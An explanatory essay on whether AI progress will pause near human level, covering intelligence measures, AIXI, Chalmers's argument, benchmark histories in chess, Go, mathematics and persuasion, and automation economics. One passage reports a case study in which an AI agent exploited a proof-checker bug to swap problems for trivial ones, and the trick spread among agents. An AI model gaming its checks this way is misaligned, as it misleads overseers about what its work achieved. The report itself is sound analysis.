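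Copies of a machine could far surpass any individual by sharing their experience. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years sees 200,000 patients in a career. Ten thousand copies of a machine doctor, each seeing 20 patients a day, would see that many in one day. If their developer could combine the adjustments each copy made while learning, every copy would gain a career's worth of experience each day.

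Some of this hasn't happened yet. Developers generally fix a model's internal settings before releasing it, so it doesn't learn from its work as a young doctor does. Learning to make decisions from records of other people's choices can also work poorly, because the records don't show what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of near-identical systems gains from its size. Human teams do well partly because their members know different things, but a thousand copies of one model may all misread a brief in the same way.

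### Measuring intelligence without reference to people

In 2007 Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a definition of intelligence that does not mention human beings. They treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth, so simple environments count for most.

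Suppose there were only two environments, with programs of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simpler one and nothing in the other scores 0.1. An agent that earns 0.5 in both scores about 0.078. The first agent scores higher even though it fails in one environment, so under this measure a high score in one environment can make up for failure in another, just as a strength can make up for a gap in a simple average of mental abilities.

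Hutter had already described AIXI, an idealised agent that gets the highest possible score. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and initially gives simpler ones higher probability. It updates these probabilities after each observation and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward across all the hypotheses. It explores when the information is likely to increase that reward and stops when it isn't. No agent can get a higher average score across all environments when simpler ones are given more weight, although a specialist can beat AIXI in a particular environment.

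No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider every possible program, and no general method can find the shortest program that generates an environment. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but in the brute-force versions, each equal gain in score requires much more computing power than the last.

The mathematics therefore gives a continuous scale with no special mark at human level and a maximum that nobody can reach. Nobody can calculate a person's score, so the formula doesn't rule out that people are already close to the highest score a physical machine could achieve. The distance between brains and Lloyd's limit is a better reason to doubt this than anything in the theory of AIXI. A system could also raise its score by mastering computable puzzles that no one cares about. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter,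 say they don't use the measure literally. They suggest that training a large model to predict text may approximate the part of AIXI that makes predictions, but they call the arguments that current methods can be taken all the way to superintelligence incomplete and inconclusive.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, reject universal measures as a goal in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, by which no learning method is best for every problem, and argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. The theorem is a weaker objection to the Legg–Hutter measure than it looks, because it assumes that all problems count equally, whereas the measure gives simpler ones more weight. The point about energy is harder to answer,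 since AIXI scores highest only by having unlimited computing power.

They also think that human ability is a poor yardstick. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but ordinary programs beat him easily, so he is good at chess only by comparison with other people. People find it easier to walk across a cluttered room than to play chess because evolution prepared them for walking but not for chess. With computers, chess has been the easier task to automate. On this view, people are specialists in what their ancestors needed, and they think their abilities are general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

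Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains don't have enough of any of these. Arithmetic supports them, since a person working at one step a second without sleep would need about 63 years to carry out the 2 billion steps that a processor completes in one second. Still, people have learned to fly aircraft and prove theorems, which they did not evolve to do, so "specialised" understates their range.

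If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, "human level" covers hundreds of different levels, one for each skill. Machines could stop near all of them only through many coincidences or because of some common cause. They also expect specialised systems to beat general ones, and would make rapid adaptation to new tasks the goal instead of AGI. That expectation counts against a single machine that is far above people at everything, but not against a collection of machines that are each far above people at something.

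### Chalmers's extendible method

For the step from AI (as intelligent as an average person) to AI+ (more intelligent than anybody), Chalmers offers this argument:

1. If there is AI, somebody will have produced it by an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.
2. If the method is extendible, people will soon be able to extend it.
3. Extending it will produce AI+.

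It follows that AI+ will arrive soon after AI, unless a disaster or a decision prevents it. The second and third premises are true by the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on the first.

Some methods of creating intelligence are not extendible, meaning that improving the method doesn't produce greater intelligence. Chalmers notes that people already produce human-level intelligence by having children, but getting better at conception doesn't make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar limit, since a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers thinks machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, because a developer can improve the algorithm or run it for longer. He also expects that copied brains running on fast hardware would help people find an extendible method. Freethought Blogs objects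 that nobody can model even a nematode worm with 959 cells, let alone a brain. If this rules out brain copying, AI would have to come from one of the other routes, which would support Chalmers's first premise.

Machines might stop near human level if people are at the upper limit of possible intelligence, or on a local peak with no easy path to anything higher. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had only recently happened to reach such a limit. Also, no law of nature can forbid the levels between the average person and the most intelligent one, because people already occupy all of them.

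The argument is weakest at the word "easily". A method could improve quickly up to human level and then stop responding to more effort, in which case it would not be extendible. By assuming an extendible method, Chalmers assumes much of what a sceptic would deny. His main evidence is that better computer products have always followed soon after each new one. That is reasonable evidence about technology in general, but developers now train AI largely on human writing, and earlier technologies did not depend on human examples this way.

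### Can a model outgrow human data?

Human data is the most plausible single cause that would keep machines near human level at many skills at once. A model that learns to predict human writing perfectly will write as people do, mistakes included. Genewein and colleagues describe a more careful version of this objection, proposed by their coauthor Alexander Lerchner, which they call the abstraction barrier. Current models absorb and recombine concepts that people worked out from experience over thousands of years, but they may be unable to form new concepts of that kind from raw observations.

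They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose developers had trained a modern model on just as much text, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. The model seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. Hassabis has proposed a similar test, in which an AI gets the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and has to come up with general relativity.

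Both tests require much more than human-level ability. Hardly any physicist of the time could have passed Hassabis's test, and a person who had read only pre-Newtonian books would presumably fail the other. A machine that could use every existing concept expertly but never invent one would outperform nearly everyone at nearly all paid work. So if the abstraction barrier exists, it is closer to the limit of what humanity knows than to the limit of what one person can do.

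Prediction can also require more than imitation. If a textbook prints a long number followed by its prime factors, the author may have started with the primes and multiplied them. A model that predicts the factors correctly has to factor the number, which is much harder than multiplying.

A more important reply is that models no longer learn only from human examples. In training on checkable rewards, a model attempts a problem, a computer checks the answer, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, without any human games. At each move it searched ahead for a better move than the one it would have picked without searching, then trained itself to match the result. It repeated this until it was far better than any human player. Genewein and colleagues report that later training stages, often with artificial tasks of this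 kind, have begun to overtake the original training on human data as the largest use of computing power.

The same method works for mathematics when a model writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of recent AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them formalised in Lean. If the new theorems are sound, the models have gone beyond their human data in at least one field, though it is the field where checking is easiest.

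The case for machines surpassing human level is weaker in fields where answers can't be checked quickly and automatically. Only an experiment can confirm a new idea in biology, and faster computers don't make cells grow faster. Nobody has an automatic way to check whether a management decision is wise. METR's finding that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement fits this pattern. Developers can have models produce more training text, which may matter because good human text could run out later this decade. But models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output tend to get worse, so developers also need a way to select the good examples.

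Automatic checks can fail too. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which researchers asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents denounced the cheating and staged a boycott, but they could not punish it. Rewarding those "proofs" in training would have made the agents better at cheating instead of improving their mathematics.

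The human-data objection therefore suggests that uneven progress is more likely than a general halt. Machines would far surpass people in mathematics and programming but stay closer to human level in work that only people can judge.

### Speed and headroom

Speed is not the same as ability. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence.

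A human-level machine could achieve more by running faster, since people achieve more when they have longer to think. Sotala points out that even a 10 per cent speed advantage gives a mind more than an extra month every year. Speed also allows more attempts at a problem, which help most when success is easy to recognise, as when a programmer keeps whatever code passes the tests. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts is about 95 per cent, though more attempts don't help if the machine has no chance of solving the problem.

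More hardware doesn't always make a mind faster either. Sotala uses Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computing. If a fraction f of a job can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n).

If 90 per cent of a job can run in parallel, a thousand processors finish it 9.9 times as fast as one, and no number of processors can make it 10 times as fast. Extra processors are more useful for solving larger problems than for getting quicker answers, because the part that can run in parallel usually grows with the size of the problem.

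Some tasks also leave little room to do better than people already do. A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could only draw against one. Randomness also limits performance. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the best strategy is to guess heads every time, which is right 60 per cent of the time. Someone who guesses heads on only 60 per cent of throws will be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time, so even the most intelligent machine could beat that person by only eight percentage points.

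Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, suggests that the same may be true of open-ended work. Computers beat people by an enormous margin at multiplication and by a much smaller one at chess. Perhaps the margin keeps shrinking as tasks get more complex, because the number of possibilities grows so quickly and people already perform close to the useful maximum.

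The essay also contains a good argument for the opposite view. In a complex project, differences in skill multiply. A programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary, and who takes twice as long over each one, needs four times as long overall. More layers of planning widen the gap further, so complex work may have the most room for improvement beyond human level. Differences between people also suggest that there is room to improve. If everyone were near the maximum at physics, Einstein could not have been so far ahead of his colleagues. Even the smaller margin in chess is enough for the best program to beat the best human almost every time.

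The room to improve on human performance probably varies a lot between jobs. A more intelligent bookkeeper can't improve on accounts that are already correct, although a machine could produce them faster and more cheaply. Science and chip design have no such obvious limit. A machine could therefore be only slightly better than a person at most jobs but much better at a few, possibly including AI research.

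### How far is it to superintelligence?

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as far more than being somewhat better than people. They use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem, and finish in about a tenth of the time or less, in virtually every field. For a group of 20,000, that means matching 200,000 person-years of expert work within a year. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, since otherwise they might build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

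A machine as good as a leading expert in every field would not be superintelligent in this sense, although it would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition of AGI if it were cheap enough. The evidence that machines can pass human level is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can reach this kind of superintelligence.

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from one to the other, which developers could follow at the same time:

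- more computing power, larger models and more data
- new algorithms that replace or greatly change current methods
- large groups of AGIs that divide up work as companies do
- AI that speeds up AI research, which then produces better AI.

The third route does not require any individual machine to exceed human level. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of running a given AI system falls by a factor of four each year. If that continued, the budget for running one AGI would run about a million copies ten years later (4¹⁰ ≈ 1 million). But Second Thoughts points out that a million copies of Einstein would not do a million times his work, because they would spend much of their time on routine tasks or waiting for experiments. Genewein and colleagues think groups of machines are unlikely to level off near human intelligence, but they are less sure about individual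 systems.

Running out of money is another possible reason for a pause. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Ten more years at that rate would multiply spending by about 9,500, which no economy could afford. When investment slows, progress may slow with it. Machines would stay near human level only if the slowdown happened to come just as they reached it.

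### What would still limit a superintelligence

Even a superintelligence would have limits. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, so a computer that runs on a brain's 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Experiments and construction also take time. If a medical trial has to follow patients for five years, a brilliant analyst can design it better but still has to wait five years for the full results.

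Incomplete knowledge is another limit. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would then extend the forecast by only

2 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 20 days.

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that a faster computer barely helps. If each added item doubles the number of combinations to check, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items. There is also no program that can work out, for every other program, whether that program will eventually stop.

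These limits restrict practical ability less than they seem to. No machine will ever play provably perfect chess, because there are too many possible games, yet programs play superb chess by using good shortcuts. For most problems, the only way to find out how good the shortcuts are is to look for them. Genewein and colleagues therefore decline to predict whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate. The same limits apply to people, so they are no reason for machines to stop near human level.

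People might deliberately stop machines near human level. Genewein and colleagues think that accidents or a public backlash could lead governments to cap what AI companies may build, though economic and military competition would discourage such caps. Chalmers considers a lack of will, or active prevention, the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion. When he discussed the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent AI or AI+, because doing so would make another country more likely to build it first.

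## How quickly have machines passed through the human range?

If nothing stops machines at human level, it matters how long they take to improve from the level of a poor human performer to that of the best. Forty years would give people time to notice and adjust, but if it took a month, hardly anyone would encounter a "human-level" machine.

### How wide is the human range?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that the range is narrow. On his scale of intelligence, the village idiot and Einstein are almost the same point, with a chimpanzee far below both, whereas people tend to picture the two at opposite ends. He reasons that human brains are nearly identical compared with the brains of other animals, so a developer who can build a machine as clever as one person should need little extra work to match any other. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, describes what would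 follow, though she calls the argument only superficially plausible. A machine would be "superhuman before you notice it's nearly human", rather than spending years employable but mediocre. The period between reaching the economic threshold and becoming superhuman would then be almost too short to matter.

*The range of human intelligence*, by Katja Grace's research group AI Impacts, argues instead that human abilities vary widely. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. A 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. AI Impacts grants that nobody knows how much of these gaps comes from intelligence and how much from training.

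Similar brains can perform differently, just as similar bodies can. The fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners. But AI Impacts also cautions against reading much into the spread of human ability, because harmful mutations keep appearing and some brains will therefore always work worse than others. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but that doesn't show that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Neither the similarity of brains nor the spread of test scores can show how much work it takes to move a machine from one end of the human range to the other, so the record of machines' progress is better evidence.

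### Chess, Go and draughts

AI Impacts has estimated when machines reached beginner level at several tasks and when they caught up with the best people. The dates below come from its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), which covers a test of image recognition, and from Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

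| Task | Beginner level | Level of the best people | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 years |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | 38 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

AI Impacts (2020) also found that the video game StarCraft took about twenty years, and then only to a high professional level.

Some of these dates are uncertain. The 1957 chess figure comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find, and the draughts history relies on Wikipedia articles that contradict one another. Chinook, the 1994 draughts program, took the title without beating the champion, Marion Tinsley, who withdrew with cancer after six draws. Even if the dates are off by five years, machines still took decades to cross the human range in all three board games.

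The first complete chess program seems to have played like a beginner straight away, so machines spent almost no time below the human range and then half a century inside it. This is almost the opposite of what we would expect if the human range were narrow.

People usually date the end of that climb to 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. One match doesn't show who is stronger overall, so AI Impacts uses 2006, when the program Rybka had an Elo rating of 2902 and Kasparov, the highest-rated human, had 2851. For a rating lead of D points, the Elo formula gives an expected score of

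E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Rybka's lead of 51 points was worth an expected score of only 57 per cent. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, nearly 700 points above the human record, Magnus Carlsen's 2882. A lead of 700 gives

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−1.75)) ≈ 0.98.

Carlsen at his best could have expected about two points from a hundred games, for instance from four draws and 96 losses.

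Between 1957 and 2006 the best chess program gained about 43 rating points a year, and over the next 14 years it gained about 47. Programs earn their ratings largely by playing other programs, so the comparison with people is approximate, but the ratings show no sign that progress slowed or sped up at the level of the human champion.

Progress in Go may have sped up. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. By October its developers had a version, trained only by playing against itself, that beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Under the Elo formula, that win rate corresponds to a gain of about 360 points in five months, which would have taken chess programs about eight years at their usual pace. In draughts, researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so a program can now improve only at exploiting weaker opponents' mistakes.

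People remained useful in chess for some time after machines had beaten them, because a strong player working with a program could outplay the same program on its own. Programs alone seem to have overtaken such teams around 2017, about eleven years after Rybka and twenty after Deep Blue, though the date is uncertain because few good tests exist. For a decade or so, a company that needed the best possible chess moves would have had a reason to pay a human analyst, even though the software was better than any analyst. This is evidence against expecting jobs to vanish as soon as a machine outperforms the people doing them. The advantage of adding a human did end, however, and how long it lasted in chess is weak evidence of how long it would last in accountancy.

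### Why image recognition was different

Image recognition fits Yudkowsky's picture much better. Developers took at least 14 years to get machines to the level of an untrained person, but only three more to pass a trained one.

The human baselines for ImageNet came from very few people. In the test, a person or program sees a picture and guesses five categories, and the answer counts as correct if the right category is among them. For the untrained level, AI Impacts used five people, made up of its staff and a few friends, whose median score was 81 per cent. For the trained level, it used one annotator, who had practised on a few hundred pictures and then made errors on 5.1 per cent of a test set of 1,500. A system beat that in 2015 with an error rate of 4.5 per cent. The distance from beginner to expert was bound to be short, because nobody trains for ImageNet from childhood as chess champions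 do for chess.

The human range may also be narrow for skills that everyone picks up and wide for skills that take years of study. In an online comment on Yudkowsky's diagram, bob unwin9 points out that Einstein and the village idiot share most of their fast, automatic abilities. Both learned a native language without lessons, recognise objects, and can guess what other people want. They differ in slow, deliberate reasoning. If the range does vary by skill in this way, both sides of the dispute are partly right, and machines should take a long time to see or walk as well as even the least skilled person, then overtake nearly everyone soon afterwards.

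Even the ImageNet crossing was less complete than it looked, because a machine can pass people on a benchmark years before it passes them at the ability the benchmark is named after. Many of the ImageNet categories are dog breeds, which most people can't name even though they can easily recognize a dog. Karlsson's *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* describes a later study that allowed several correct labels and separated objects from living things. There the median person scored 99 per cent and the best model 95. MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* also reported that people still outperformed the models of the time in real-world uses.

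### Mathematics in five years

AI Impacts collected its cases before language models could do much mathematics. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that five years ago OpenAI gave a set of school problems to children aged nine to twelve, who scored 60 per cent. OpenAI's model scored 55 per cent, which delighted the researchers. In 2023 the company's best model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT.

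Contests offer better human baselines than most benchmarks, because selected, motivated people work on the same problems under a time limit. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported solving five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal, though a few of the teenage contestants solved all six. That September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, while the best team of three students solved 11.

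FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, was supposed to last longer than earlier benchmarks. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the top level, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated.

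The correction accounts for some of the rise. In June 2026 Epoch AI repaired 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If the answer key was wrong for all 19, a perfect mathematician could have scored only 62 per cent on the original set. But scores were already climbing quickly before the correction. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent.

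Another worry is that OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, could see 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used for scoring, along with their solutions. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* checked whether this gave the model an advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it could not, so there was no sign that the access had helped.

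The human baseline comes from the easier tiers. In Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams at MIT and had four and a half hours, with internet access, to solve 23 problems. The average team solved 19 per cent, and 35 per cent were solved by at least one team. o4-mini solved 22 per cent, all of which at least one team had also solved. After adjusting for the mix of difficulty in the full set, Epoch estimated the human level at 30 to 50 per cent. About a year later, Claude Fable 5 scored 87 per cent on those tiers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. People would have done better with more time, and no team had an expert in every field, but those limitations probably don't explain a gap of 37 points or more.

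Chess took ten times as long as this whole climb from long division to research-level problems. One likely reason is that developers now increase their resources much faster. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Effective compute, which also counts larger budgets and better algorithms, now grows about tenfold a year. Over the 49 years that chess took, growth of 1.5-fold a year multiplies computing power by

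1.5⁴⁹ ≈ 4 × 10⁸.

At a tenfold increase each year, the same multiplication takes 8.6 years. This is a loose comparison, since chess programmers also improved their algorithms and mathematics is a different skill. But it shows how crossing the human range could require a lot of effort, as Grace thinks, and still take only a few years.

Many mathematical problems are also much harder than those in these tests. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. The systems had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two (3 per cent) and the others solved none. This does not put Astra below human mathematicians, because nobody had solved any of the 68 and Bloom chose them partly for their difficulty. But it does suggest that AI systems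 fail at open problems more often than the recent run of announced breakthroughs implies. Nobody knows the overall success rate because, in the words of the mathematician Terence Tao, whom the paper quotes, "Successes are announced and failures are not".

### Persuading people

Unlike mathematics, persuasion has no answer key. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

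| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

These baselines are much stronger than five friends with a set of photographs. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

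On this test, the human range from a random member of the public to a coached champion spans 5 points, and the AI scored 4 points above the champion. In a separate experiment, participants received a £1 bonus that they could keep or give to Save the Children, and AI raised more than three times as much as canvassers from a professional fundraising firm.

But the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it exactly tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The AI therefore argued about as well as the best people, and its lead came from speed, one of the physical advantages of machines. The source of the lead makes little difference to a political campaign,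 but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether machines have better arguments.

The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The participants were volunteers talking to strangers in text, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that friends, experienced salespeople or people speaking face to face might do better.

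### Driving, robots and other slow cases

Machines have progressed much more slowly at driving. In 2004 the US military held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best entrant covered less than eight miles. Waymo opened fully driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and its own figures show that they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on comparable roads. But driverless taxis still work only in cities that their operators have chosen and prepared for, while teenagers learn to drive in a few dozen hours and can then drive in a country they have never visited. Whether machines have passed people at driving depends on whether the measure is safety in prepared cities, speed of learning, or the ability to drive in unfamiliar places.

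Robots that handle objects are further behind. When AI Impacts looked into this some years ago, a specialist estimated that two decades of work on grasping had covered less than 1 per cent of the distance to human level. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) wrote that AI systems were still very poor at robotics and remote work. Like Goldfeder and colleagues, he thinks evolution prepared people for some tasks and not others. He expects machines to catch up soonest where they have plenty of data and people have no evolved advantage, as in science.

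Erdil also warns against assuming that slow fields stay slow. He reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do that omits programming, mathematics and reading comprehension. AI has improved at remote work since he wrote, as rising scores on the Remote Labor Index show. Robotics may follow, but a robot can't practise on real dishes as quickly as a program can play Go against itself.

### What uneven progress does to a single threshold

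Machines are far above people at some tasks and below them at others, a pattern researchers call jaggedness. Toner argues that definitions of AGI would roughly have coincided if AI had advanced smoothly, from mouse to chimpanzee to human or from preschooler to PhD, but that jaggedness has made them diverge.

A more radical objection is that intelligence doesn't form a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that a graph of intelligence rising exponentially makes sense only if all levels of intelligence can be put in order. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* calls this a quibble, like denying that a machine can be larger than a person because "largeness" is ill-defined. The reply works for a machine that exceeds people in every dimension, since we can rank it above them without an exact definition of intelligence. It works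 less well for today's systems, which exceed people in some dimensions and fall short in others.

Suppose a basket contains five skills, and machines overtake people at them in 2006, 2025, 2026, 2032 and 2045. The first three could be chess, contest programming and persuasion by text, while the last two dates are invented. A definition that requires "most" of the skills is met in 2026, and one that requires all of them is met 19 years later, in 2045, although both sound like descriptions of human-level AI. By 2045, machines have been better than every chess player for 39 years and better than champion debaters for 19. If the skills overtaken earlier kept improving as chess did after 2006, machines would by then be far better than people at most of the basket.

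A machine that only just meets a strict definition such as HLMI will therefore match people at the tasks that are hardest for machines and exceed them, often enormously, at nearly everything else, so it will not resemble a person. By then, much of what people expect AGI to change may already have changed, one field at a time. Genewein and colleagues similarly suggest that a series of transformative changes may be a better image than a single step at human level.

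Machines could still pass people at many tasks at about the same time if those tasks depend on one missing ability. Learning on the job is the obvious candidate. Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with its memory intact, which shows how much a single fix can improve performance, at least in puzzle games. If poor long-term learning is what holds machines back in hundreds of occupations, fixing it could take them past people in many of those occupations within a year or two. This would feel like crossing a threshold, even though machines had mastered most of the separate skills long before.

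## What happens to economic growth if machines do most work, or all of it?

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as machines that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys requires them to do so at every task. The two milestones could have very different effects on growth. As long as people still do a few essential tasks, those tasks can hold back the whole economy. Once machines do them too, the supply of human labour no longer limits what the economy can produce.

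### How the last tasks hold back the rest

A hospital with free, unlimited anaesthesia can't carry out more operations without more surgeons, because anaesthesia can't replace surgeons. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is above 1, buyers switch to the cheaper input so readily that they spend a growing share of their money on it. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and buyers spend a shrinking share on whichever gets cheaper.

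Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, combine the skills of a firm's workers with an elasticity of one half. The same formula can describe a whole economy. With n equally important tasks, and x for the amount of each that gets done,

output = n ÷ (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ).

Suppose there are ten tasks, with one worker doing one unit of each, so that output is 10 ÷ 10 = 1. Machines then take over nine of the tasks and do them in unlimited amounts at no cost. Nine of the fractions shrink to zero, which leaves

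output = 10 ÷ (1/1) = 10.

However good the machines become at their nine tasks, output can't rise above 10 while one person does the tenth. If the nine displaced workers learn the tenth task, the ten of them do ten units of it, and output is

10 ÷ (1/10) = 100.

The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. If people still do a share s of the tasks and the elasticity is σ, output can rise by a factor of at most s^(−σ/(1−σ)) when workers stay put and s^(−1/(1−σ)) when they move. For 90 per cent automation this gives:

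| Elasticity | Workers stay put | Workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | No gain | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 10,000 times | 100,000 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling | No ceiling |

The evidence that tasks are complements comes from economies in which people do nearly everything that matters. Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between tasks in an economy where machines do 90 per cent of the work, and increasing it from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the ceiling on output a thousandfold.

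Bottleneck tasks limit how far automation can raise output, but even if that limit is low, the economy can grow quickly before reaching it. The growth rate also depends on how quickly machines take over the other tasks. If output rises a hundredfold over a century, the economy grows by 4.7 per cent a year. If the same rise takes 30 years, it grows by 16.6 per cent a year.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that machines can keep taking over tasks indefinitely while the economy grows at an ordinary, steady rate, provided that tasks are complements and automation proceeds at a steady pace. In the example above, output is proportional to 1/s² when workers can move, so if machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year. Machines would take some 230 years to reach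 90 per cent of tasks, and the growth figures would look normal throughout. They also found that automating research could instead make growth accelerate.

### When machines can do every task

With the last task automated, output depends on how many machines there are and on the land, energy and minerals they use. Machines can also make more machines. If people reinvest a fixed share of output in them, then

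growth = (share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines) − share of machines that wear out.

Suppose people invest 25 per cent of output and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year. If a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, the economy grows by 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 7.5 per cent. If it produces two dollars, growth is 45 per cent. So full automation removes the ceiling, but growth is explosive only if machines are cheap relative to what they produce. OpenAI's definition doesn't mention cost, so machines could meet even an "all tasks" version of it and still be too expensive to change much.

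In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) similarly get a short-term growth explosion from an ordinary undergraduate growth model. Adding machines normally brings diminishing returns because there aren't enough workers to use them, but the returns stop diminishing when machines replace the workers. They are sceptical about explosive growth in practice, but they find nothing in standard growth theory that rules it out.

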